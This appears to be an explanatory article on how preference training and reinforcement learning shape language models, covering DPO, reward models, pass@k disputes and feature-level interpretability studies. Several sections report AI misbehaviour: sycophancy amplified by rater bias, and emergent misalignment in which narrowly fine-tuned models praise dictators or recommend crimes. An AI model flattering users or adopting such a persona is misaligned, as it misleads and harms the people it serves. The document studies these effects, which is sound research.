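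Actual training departs from the optimum in other ways. In the three-answer example, the first update pushes B and C equally, but the optimum raises C's logit relative to A's by twice as much as it raises B's. If training stops early, C will be less likely than the formula predicts for the same average reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance. In an experiment it describes, the penalty increased the reward model's score at a given distance but not the true reward. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed next-token training on ordinary text into the reinforcement learning stage because performance on several standard language tests had fallen. This adds a term to the objective, which changes the optimum. The formula is therefore a good guide to the direction rewards push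 a model, but not to the exact probabilities it will end up with.

### What has changed since 2022

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. The optimum links rewards to probabilities, so we can also solve it for the reward:

$$r(y) = b \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + b \ln Z.$$

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, substituted this into the Bradley–Terry model. The term with $Z$ is the same for both answers to a request and cancels, which leaves a loss that contains only the language model's own probabilities:

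$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\!\left( b \ln \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - b \ln \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)} \right).$$

In the example with $b = 1$, the logarithm of the ratio is 0.23 for B and −0.77 for A. The difference of 1 equals the gap between their rewards. Developers can therefore train on a fixed set of comparisons without sampling new answers. Rafailov and colleagues tested this method on models of up to 6 billion weights, and it did at least as well as PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue. One weakness is that the loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, provided the other answer's probability falls faster.

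The comparisons do not have to come from people. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an assistant trained without human labels of harmful answers. Its developers wrote a short list of principles and used a language model's judgements in place of those labels. They could change the objective by editing the principles instead of collecting new labels. The Bradley–Terry model and the penalty work as before, but human judgement enters through the wording of the principles.

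The formula also covers verifiable rewards. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and training uses the same penalty, the weight of every correct answer is multiplied by $e^{1/b}$. A starting model that is right 20% of the time would be right 65% of the time at the optimum for $b = 0.5$. As $b$ approaches zero, this share approaches 100%, while the correct answers keep their odds relative to one another. The limiting probabilities are exactly the starting model's probabilities given that the answer is correct, so the Bayesian reading fits this case best.

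### Why a few thousand comparisons can be enough

Ouyang and colleagues built the reward model from a fine-tuned language model. They removed the matrix that produces logits and trained the network to output a single number instead. Starting from a language model helps because 33,000 requests would be a poor basis for learning what an answer is, or whether one addresses the question.

In the simplest version, the reward is $r = w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the last layer's representation of the request and answer, and $w$ is a new list of weights. Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that fitting $w$ is then a logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' representations. For LLaMA 7B, $w$ has 4,096 numbers, compared with 7 billion in the whole network. Developers usually train the other weights as well, but this training starts from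 the features that pretraining and fine-tuning have already formed.

Suppose one feature measures whether an answer is correct and another whether it is long, and both weights in $w$ start at zero. In the first comparison, the preferred answer is correct and long, and the other is neither. A step of size 1 raises both weights to 0.5. In the second, a short correct answer is preferred to a long wrong one. The two answers now have equal rewards, so the next step raises the weight for correctness to 1 and lowers the weight for length to 0. A network without a feature for correctness would first have to learn one from the same data.

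The example also shows how the signal can mislead. If every preferred answer were both correct and long, training on the comparisons would reward length as much as correctness. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, stress that options usually differ in many ways, so a choice doesn't show which difference mattered. A student who picks Brown over Penn State probably wants small classes, but a preference for names early in the alphabet would explain the choice equally well.

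Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward models had learned more than the habits of particular raters. They split the raters into five groups and trained on four at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by raters in the training groups and 69.6% by raters in the group left out. Raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the models predicted a new rater's choices almost as well as another rater would. This test doesn't show how much pretraining contributed to the models' accuracy. Training a reward model from random weights on the same comparisons would measure that more directly.

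### Reading preferences from reward models

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on reward models to detect six properties of an answer. Each probe assigned one of two labels, such as helpful or unhelpful. The table compares a baseline based on LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct with GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, a reward model that others built from the same language model.

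| Property | Baseline | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Helpfulness | 66.3% | 71.1% |
| Correctness | 69.4% | 72.6% |
| Coherence | 67.0% | 69.9% |
| Complexity | 89.1% | 91.1% |
| Verbosity | 79.1% | 82.2% |

Harmlessness is much easier to read from the reward model, but the other differences are small. About 58% of the answers in the helpfulness data count as helpful, so a probe that always gave that label would score almost as well. Five other reward models all scored exactly 90.9% for complexity, so their probes may have given nearly every answer the more common label.

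The effect of preference training is also uncertain. Huo and colleagues contrast the baseline with a model trained on large-scale preference data, but elsewhere they say their baselines were trained on preference data too. In their results, no reward model ranked high on every property, so a single score can hide how unevenly a model captures the properties that score combines.

They then trained ten reward models on between 50,000 and 400,000 comparisons and used each one to train a language model. For every property, probe accuracy and answer quality had a correlation above 0.8. Larger data sets could have improved both, so this isn't strong evidence that the features caused the better answers.

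A second experiment used the representations during training. The researchers grouped representations of labelled answers into clusters for the six properties and ignored the reward for any new answer far from every cluster. The resulting language model won 62.5% of comparisons with the starting model, against 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of answers at random. The representations therefore help identify unreliable rewards. These features have passed the reading test, but nobody ran the intervention test by changing the helpfulness feature to see whether the reward changed.

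Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for preferences in a frozen text encoder rather than a reward model. They asked a language model for reasons to choose each of two options and condensed the reasons into named dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth. For each dimension, they fitted a direction in the encoder's representations. The dimensions accounted for 14% to 17% of the variation between options for moral dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for answers written by language models.

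In experiments on dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each, preference models that used these directions predicted new choices better than models that used random ones. So directions that help predict a person's preferences can exist before any training on that person's choices. The result is less informative about RLHF because coverage of language-model answers was weaker.

### Approval and sycophancy

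A reward model learns which answers raters approve of, and these may not be the answers that help, because raters can miss mistakes and may not know what the person who wrote the request wanted. Approval also depends on the instructions raters receive. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. They describe the result as alignment with a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, rather than with human values in general.

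The best-documented consequence is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the main early evidence. Perez and colleagues found that sycophantic behaviour tends to increase with model size. Sharma and colleagues found it in several commercial assistants. They also found, in existing human comparisons, that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

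The formula for the optimum shows how training can amplify a slight bias in raters' preferences. Suppose a user makes a false claim, and the starting model agrees with it 30% of the time. If raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, its reward is higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. At the optimum, the model agrees 39% of the time for $b = 1$, 76% for $b = 0.2$ and 96% for $b = 0.1$, so a weaker penalty amplifies the bias more. If raters had instead preferred the correction in 60% of comparisons, training would make agreement rarer.

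For a strong penalty, the change in any property $A$ of the answers is approximately its covariance with the reward under the starting model, divided by $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] \approx \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[A] + \frac{1}{b}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(A, r).$$

If $A$ is 1 when the answer agrees and 0 otherwise, the covariance is positive whenever agreeing answers have the higher average reward. In the example it is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.41 = 0.085$, which predicts 38.5% agreement for $b = 1$, close to the exact 39%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) develops this kind of analysis. It also cautions that the earlier evidence is mostly observational and often does not show whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both cause the increase.

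In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users reported that ChatGPT was praising trivial messages and endorsing dangerous decisions. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was partly responsible, because it had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. For GPT-5, OpenAI added a reward specifically to reduce sycophancy, according to the system card listed in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026).

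*SWAY* (2026) measures how sycophancy varies with the wording of a request. The table gives its scores on posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly, for requests that express strong commitment to a view. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Model | Plain statement | Imperative | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Mistral | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Gemma | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
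| Claude Sonnet | 0.16 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.07 |

The Claude models score much lower than the others with plain statements and questions, but Claude Opus scores about the same as Llama and Gemma with imperatives. A model may therefore resist one form of pressure but not another, and a test with a single wording could miss this. These scores come from finished models, so they can't show whether the differences arose from the comparisons, the rewards or an earlier stage of training.

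## Whether post-training creates concepts or selects among them

Human comparisons could make a model more helpful by building a concept of helpfulness that the network lacked. They could also make the network rely more on a concept that pretraining had already formed. The view that post-training mostly selects among existing concepts rests on three premises:

1. Feedback carries too little information to build concepts.
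2. Post-training changes little inside the network.
3. A base model reaches the same correct answers if it tries often enough.

The premises concern the data, the network and its answers respectively, so evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

### How much information feedback carries

Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings of up to nine answers per request. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so each ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, and the rankings for all 33,000 requests carry at most about 610,000 bits. Even at one bit per token, Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens would carry almost ten million times as much. Selecting among existing features needs far less information, since 20 bits are enough to identify one feature in a million.

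An automatic check gives at most one bit per answer. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to a request and raises or lowers the probability of each according to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer out of eight is correct, $A$ is 2.65 for that answer and −0.38 for each of the others. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the request has no effect. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time gets at least one success in only 8% of groups of eight. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard training therefore lacks an effective way past the base model's limits, because the problems that most need a new approach provide nothing to reinforce.

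A little feedback can lead a network to learn something new. Christiano and colleagues' backflipping robot had no pretrained skills to select from. People only had to indicate which movements looked better, and the robot learned the backflip over many attempts. A new feature built from existing ones also takes little information to specify. For example, a weighted sum of ten existing features takes only ten numbers.

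Wrong answers can also help if the algorithm uses them. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a model with 7 billion weights only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, making those answers less likely. On two difficult benchmarks, the model then solved more problems within 256 attempts than it had before training.

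The premise also leaves out supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on whole answers. When a stronger model writes those answers, this is called distillation. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that distillation could expand the range of problems a model can solve, but concluded that reinforcement learning did not.

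### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models before and after training with seven algorithms, including PPO and direct preference optimization. Training had changed only 5% to 30% of the weights. Runs with different data, random seeds or algorithms changed substantially more of the same weights than they would have by chance.

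*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that over 70% of weights kept their starting values during reinforcement learning, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed most of them. Its authors then repeated the reinforcement learning while freezing every weight that the original run had left unchanged. More than 99.9% of the weights ended up within 0.0001 of their values in the original run, though over 70% had to match because neither run changed them.

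Changing a small share of a network's weights can still change much of what it computes. In a model with 7 billion weights, 5% is 350 million. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the changes reached almost every matrix and were nearly full-rank, which means they could affect each matrix's output in almost every dimension. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, changing only the 4,096 entries on the diagonal, or 0.02% of the total, is enough to alter all 4,096 output dimensions. The number of changed weights is therefore weak evidence about concepts, and comparing features is more informative.

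### Features in base and chat models

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. A latent whose decoder direction for the base model has length zero appears to represent a concept that only the chat model has. Earlier researchers had suggested that fine-tuning introduced such concepts.

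A standard crosscoder produced 3,176 of these chat-only latents, but most were artefacts. One cause is the penalty on the length of each direction. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and its latent has an activation of 1. The crosscoder chooses the length $d$ of the base direction to minimise

$$(0.4 - d)^2 + \lambda d.$$

The best length for the base direction is $0.4 - \lambda/2$, which falls to zero at $\lambda = 0.8$ even though the base model has the feature at 40% of its strength in the chat model. A shared concept can also look as if it belongs to the chat model alone because the crosscoder can rebuild it from different latents in the base model.

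To find these artefacts, the researchers rescaled each chat-only direction and measured how well it could explain the base model's representations. They also trained a crosscoder that had no length penalty and instead kept only the most active latents across each batch of texts. Most of its chat-only latents passed the check, including latents for false statements by the user, jokes, requests to rephrase a text, and questions about the model's own feelings.

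Minder and colleagues then added chat-specific latents to the base model's representations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and compared the predictions with those of the unmodified chat model. Adding the top half of the 3,176 latents that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap in predictions over the first nine tokens they measured in each response, while adding the bottom half closed 6%. Over whole responses, though, the part of the representation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much information about chat behaviour as its latents did.

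These latents are the best candidates for new concepts in this comparison, but as Minder and colleagues acknowledge, a crosscoder doesn't distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old feature that now responds to different inputs. About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies. Ordinary text rarely contains these markers, so some of these latents may represent concepts the model already had before fine-tuning.

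### The refusal direction

Chat models often decline harmful requests, and researchers call a direction that controls this behaviour a refusal direction. If the base model already has that direction, fine-tuning may only need to make the model use it more. Minder and colleagues cite 2024 work by Arditi and colleagues and by Kissane and colleagues as evidence that directions influencing behaviour can persist through fine-tuning.

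Their own crosscoder also found several chat-only latents for refusal with different triggers. One was active on requests for harmful instructions. Another was strongly active on a hostile remark about French people but inactive on a question about how to build a bomb. Both findings would make sense if the base model had a general direction for declining and fine-tuning added more specific features that activate it. To test this, researchers could add the same direction to the base and fine-tuned models and check whether they refuse, then look in the base model for features that respond to each trigger.

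Even a refusal direction in a base model could come from post-training indirectly, through replies by earlier chatbots in the pretraining data.

### What changes during reinforcement learning

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed features through 13 checkpoints of a model with 1.5 billion weights as it learned to solve mathematics problems. They trained one sparse autoencoder on all the checkpoints together, so each latent kept the same direction throughout. Only about ten features changed substantially, and the changes were largest in the late layers. Features for arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and the start of a new step strengthened, while those for the objects and units in a problem weakened.

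The researchers then added the directions of the strengthened features to the starting model. This raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, so most of the early gain came from presenting answers in a form that the automatic check could recognise. Longer training also improved the model's mathematics, with another 2,000 steps raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

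In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) looked for a change in how a model represents mistakes. They planted arithmetic errors in solutions by OLMo-2-1B and trained probes to detect them at 13 checkpoints. Each probe's score was the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen case with an error above one without, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores for one kind of error stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, and scores for the other two were similarly stable. A probe trained to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones scored 0.93 at the final answer but close to 0.5 at the reasoning steps.

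This suggests that reinforcement learning did not change how the model represents these errors, at least in one small model on school arithmetic. But the earliest checkpoint came after 200 steps. In Du and colleagues' run, about 86% of the increase in feature strength happened in the first 50 steps, so a similar early change in OLMo would have gone unnoticed. Both studies also started from models that had already learned to follow instructions, so they compare two stages of post-training and can't show what a base model represented.

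Li and colleagues measured effective rank throughout the post-training of a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights. It rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning, rose again during direct preference optimization, and fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. After 2,400 steps of this last stage, the model solved more competition problems than at the start when given 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given 256. The drop in effective rank thus coincided with less diverse answers, although the researchers describe their findings as primarily correlational.

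The expansion also had a drawback. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 1B checkpoints on a set of dialogues, the checkpoints with more pretraining fitted those dialogues better but did worse on a related data set.

An expansion is not evidence that fine-tuning created concepts. If three directions account for 90%, 5% and 5% of the variance, the effective rank is 1.5. Strengthening the two weak ones until the shares are 60%, 20% and 20% raises it to 2.6 without adding a direction. Selection can therefore expand a representation by strengthening weak features or compress it by strengthening dominant ones.

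### The dispute over repeated attempts

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability $p$ each time, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts per problem, $k$, grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead at $k = 128$. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning helps a model find solutions it could already produce more efficiently, but reduces the range of problems it can solve.

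Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and a trained model solves one 90% of the time and the other never. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 5%. With 64 attempts per problem, if one success is enough, the base model averages 96% and the trained model about 50%.

A model can also guess a correct answer after faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand on school mathematics problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, 24 with at least one valid solution, and the trained model had also solved 25, 23 with at least one valid solution. Karan and Du's 2025 work also supports selection. According to Bangera and Gupta's summary, a better way of sampling from the base model matched the results of reinforcement learning without any training.

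Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that answers alone are the wrong measure. They counted an attempt as a success only if the answer was correct and another language model judged the reasoning to be correct. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion weights stayed ahead of its base model for every $k$ up to 1,024.

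They also proved, in a simplified setting, that rewarding correct answers makes correct reasoning more likely, as long as such reasoning leads to correct answers more often than faulty reasoning does. This only happens if the base model already produces some correct reasoning. The theorem therefore explains how training could select for better reasoning, but not how a new kind of reasoning would arise.

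Chen and colleagues accept that standard training lowers pass@256 but dispute what this implies. If one of eight answers to a problem is correct, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, which already puts pass@256 at almost 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied. They found that after training, the model could solve some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. Some of the apparent gains could be luck, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

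They then changed the algorithm to focus training on problems with few or no correct answers. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with this version and with ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Starting model, 1 attempt | Modified training, 1 attempt | Starting model, 256 attempts | Ordinary training, 256 attempts | Modified training, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
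| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 37.1 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 24.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

The modified version avoids the loss, so verifiable rewards don't inevitably cause a decline at high $k$. The exact optimum of the penalised objective wouldn't cause a decline either, because it raises the probability of every correct answer. The evidence for an expansion is weaker. Three of the benchmarks show almost no gain over the starting model at 256 attempts, and AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so its ten-point gain amounts to three problems.

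### Longer training and new combinations

Several researchers argue that the early experiments stopped too soon. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues called ProRL reported that prolonged reinforcement learning enabled a model to solve some problems that the base model had failed despite extensive sampling. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) gives a two-stage account in which the range of solvable problems can both shrink and expand. It recommends training longer and concentrating updates on the less successful answers, an approach that largely preserved the base model's diversity in its experiments.

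Whether training expands what a model can solve depends on the task as well as the length of training. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) tested models with 7 and 32 billion weights. On competition mathematics, the smaller base model eventually caught up with its trained version, but the larger one never did. On logic puzzles, which pretraining data probably contain less often, training expanded what both sizes could solve. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a controlled study, found gains in pass@128 only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the training problems were at the edge of the model's ability.

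Training a model to execute familiar steps more reliably can also make a new solution possible in practice. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It completes the solution about four times in 100,000 attempts, and pass@256 is about 1%. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model completes the solution 12% of the time, and pass@256 is nearly 100%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes this kind of argument and calls the resulting combinations of steps new capabilities.

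Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found such combinations in a number game where a model must reach a target using given numbers. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve larger problems than those in training, including some whose calculations had a new structure. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a model with 4 billion weights reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems after training on problems made by joining two others, compared with 40% after training on the original problems. These figures are average accuracies, so they don't show whether the starting model could have solved the same problems with more attempts.

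In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning improved separate mathematical skills, but the gains didn't reliably carry over to problems that combined them. On problems that required an unfamiliar strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. One difference is that *Composition-RL* trained on combined problems, while *OMEGA* trained on the skills separately.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still described the question as unresolved. The case for selection is strongest for short training runs on mathematics and code that pretraining covered well, and weakest for tasks it covered thinly and for long chains of steps. Pass@k counts correct answers rather than concepts, and a model could develop a new concept without solving more problems, or solve more problems by combining concepts it already had.

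### Narrow training with broad effects

Post-training can also change a model's general behavior. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment and observed it in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a broader set of 48. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

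One explanation is that the examples change what kind of author the model imitates. If the model starts with a 5% chance that the author is malicious, and a malicious author is ten times as likely as anyone else to write unexplained insecure code, then by Bayes' rule one example raises that chance to 34%. Both kinds of author would be about equally likely to write insecure code for a security course, so such an example would change the chance little. Another explanation is that the weight changes that help the model write insecure code also happen to affect unrelated answers.

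Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether the relevant representation exists before the narrow fine-tuning. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical answers after describing the speaker as either dangerously reckless or careful, so the difference between the representations reflected the speaker's supposed character. In each of four unrelated subject areas, he found a small set of persona vectors, or directions for character traits. The sets shared about half of their content, hundreds of times more than random directions would.

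When Nadaf removed these directions throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding Nadaf's directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is strong causal evidence that the original model already had a broad representation of character and that narrow training can act through it.

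Nadaf's study has important limits. Removing the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the intervention didn't cleanly separate that behaviour from the broader misalignment. In his runs with insecure code, training on the educational version produced at least as many misaligned answers as training on the original, unlike in Betley and colleagues' experiment. He also took the directions from one model that had already been through instruction training, so it is unclear whether pretraining formed them. Repeating the extraction on the base version of the same model would help settle this.

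Studies using sparse autoencoders point to similar concepts. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to features that represent a type of character. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compared features before and after misaligned fine-tuning in several models. Features for sarcasm, manipulation, roleplay and attempts to bypass restrictions became stronger, while features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant became weaker. The pattern was clearest in the middle layers. However, most of the features that changed had no obvious link to alignment, and the researchers assigned the categories by hand.

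The change in assistant identity suggests that a chat model's helpful character also depends on broad features that fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken. Pretraining text contains many kinds of speaker, and post-training may select one as the default. Minder and colleagues' chat-only latents suggest that post-training also adds detail, such as how to respond to questions about the model's own experiences.

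In a hierarchy of conduct, "reckless" would be a parent of "gives reckless medical advice" and "writes insecure code". Strengthening the parent makes both behaviors more likely, even if the training examples show only one. Human feedback could work the same way if raters' choices strengthened a general feature for helpfulness. But these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on bad examples. They show that post-training can select at a high level of a hierarchy, but not that training on human comparisons usually does.

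### What would count as creation

To establish that post-training created a concept, researchers would need to show that probes can't read the concept from the base model and that no direction in that model produces the expected behaviour. Failing to find a feature there with a sparse autoencoder isn't enough. After post-training, the same concept would have to pass the reading, intervention and generality tests. Checkpoints from the true base model onward, including the first few steps of post-training, should also show the concept forming.

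The result would be more convincing if the researchers built the pretraining data themselves. They could then leave out every example of a concept and later reward behaviour that requires it. Du and colleagues designed an artificial task of this general kind, with features known in advance, to test whether reinforcement learning can create new features.

Researchers would also have to decide whether a new combination counts as a new concept. Suppose a base model has separate features for stereotypes and hostility, and fine-tuning forms a single feature that is active only when both are present and makes a refusal more likely. Under the definition of a concept used here, that feature could be new even though its parts are old. Such a feature would contradict a strict selection theory, but not the weaker theory that post-training builds on what the model learned in pretraining.

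## Inference and self-correction while a trained model runs

A trained model's weights stay fixed while it runs, but its interpretation of a word can still change as it processes more of the sentence, and it can replace an answer it has already written. "Self-correction" can mean either of these changes or the adjustment of weights during training.

| Process | What changes | Where the correction comes from | How long it lasts |
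|---|---|---|---|
| Learning in training | The weights | The next token, a comparison or a score | Until further training changes the weights again |
| Updating on context | The representations | The text the model is reading | As long as that text stays in the context |
| Revising an answer | The written answer | More of the model's own output, or an outside check | As long as the revised text stays in the context |

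Only training changes the model permanently. A new conversation starts with the same weights, and whatever the model inferred in the last one is lost unless someone puts it back into the text. A model also updates on context when it revises what it wrote, because its own earlier words are part of the text.

### Reading as Bayesian updating

Suppose the word "bat" is equally likely to mean a baseball bat or the animal, and the text then mentions a "pitcher", a word 20 times as likely in a text about baseball as in one about animals. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of 1 to 1 by 20, so the probability of baseball becomes 20/21, or about 0.95. If a later word is 40 times as likely in a text about animals, the odds of baseball fall to 1 to 2 and its probability to about 0.33.

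The best prediction of the next token is the average of the predictions under the two readings, weighted by these probabilities. If "swung" has a 4% chance of coming next in the baseball reading and 0.1% in the animal reading, its overall chance is 2.1% when the readings are equally likely and 3.8% after "pitcher". This average gives the lowest expected next-token loss, so pretraining favours networks that compute something close to it.

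Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used this idea to explain in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. If the prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability, although nobody trained it to learn from examples. Xie and colleagues assume that each pretraining document has a hidden property $c$, such as being a short biography, which affects all of its text. A model that predicts such documents perfectly computes

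$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c p(\text{next} \mid c, \text{prompt})\; p(c \mid \text{prompt}).$$

They call $c$ a concept, but it is part of their description of the data, not a feature that anyone has found in a network.

Each example in the prompt is evidence about $c$. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely possibilities for $c$, and each example is three times as likely under the right one as under any other. The probability of the right one rises to 20% after five examples and 98% after ten, while the weights stay fixed.

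A prompt like this is odd because biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the prediction still becomes optimal with enough examples, provided that each example adds more information about the task than the odd transitions take away. Their proof assumes that the model fits its training data exactly and that a simple kind of random process generates the documents. They also trained small networks on artificial documents of this kind. The networks learned in context, and removing the hidden property from the data showed that it was crucial to this.

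### Belief states in the residual stream

If a network updates probabilities in this way, its representations should contain them. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested this on data from known random processes. One process they use as an illustration repeats three steps forever: it writes 0, then 1, then a random digit. A reader who starts at an unknown point has to work out which step comes next. The reader's belief is a list of three probabilities, and each digit changes it by Bayes' rule:

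$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the old belief, and $T^{(x)}$ is a matrix of the probabilities of writing the digit $x$ and moving from one step to another. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

| Digits so far | Next step writes 0 | Next step writes 1 | Next step is random | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
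| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Three of the rows give the same prediction for the next digit but different beliefs. After "0, 1" the reader knows that a 0 will follow the random digit, whereas after "1, 0" the digit after next could be 0 or 1. A network could merge these beliefs and still predict the next digit equally well, but it would lose information it needs later.

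Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on the output of a process with three hidden states. An ideal reader's possible beliefs about the current state form a fractal inside a triangle, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the residual stream to these beliefs, and the mapped points reproduced the fractal, which had formed gradually during training. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the map alone could not have produced the pattern.

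In this process, beliefs that are far apart also give different next-token predictions, so the fractal can't show whether the network represents beliefs or predictions. A second process has 36 possible beliefs, many with identical predictions. Distances between the network's representations in this process closely matched distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) and matched distances between predictions much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$). The researchers could recover these beliefs only by combining all the layers, because the last layer no longer separated beliefs with the same prediction. These results pass the reading test, but Shai and colleagues did not test whether changing a belief inside the network would change its output.

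### Familiar tasks and new ones

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) did carry out such an intervention in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. In one experiment, each training sequence records the rolls of one of three biased dice, and the model has to infer which die. They calculated a task vector for each die by averaging the model's representations of its rolls and subtracting the overall average. After a few rolls, the representation was close to a weighted sum of the three vectors, and each vector's weight closely followed the Bayesian probability that its die had produced the rolls. Setting these weights to random values moved the model's predictions towards the ones those values imply.

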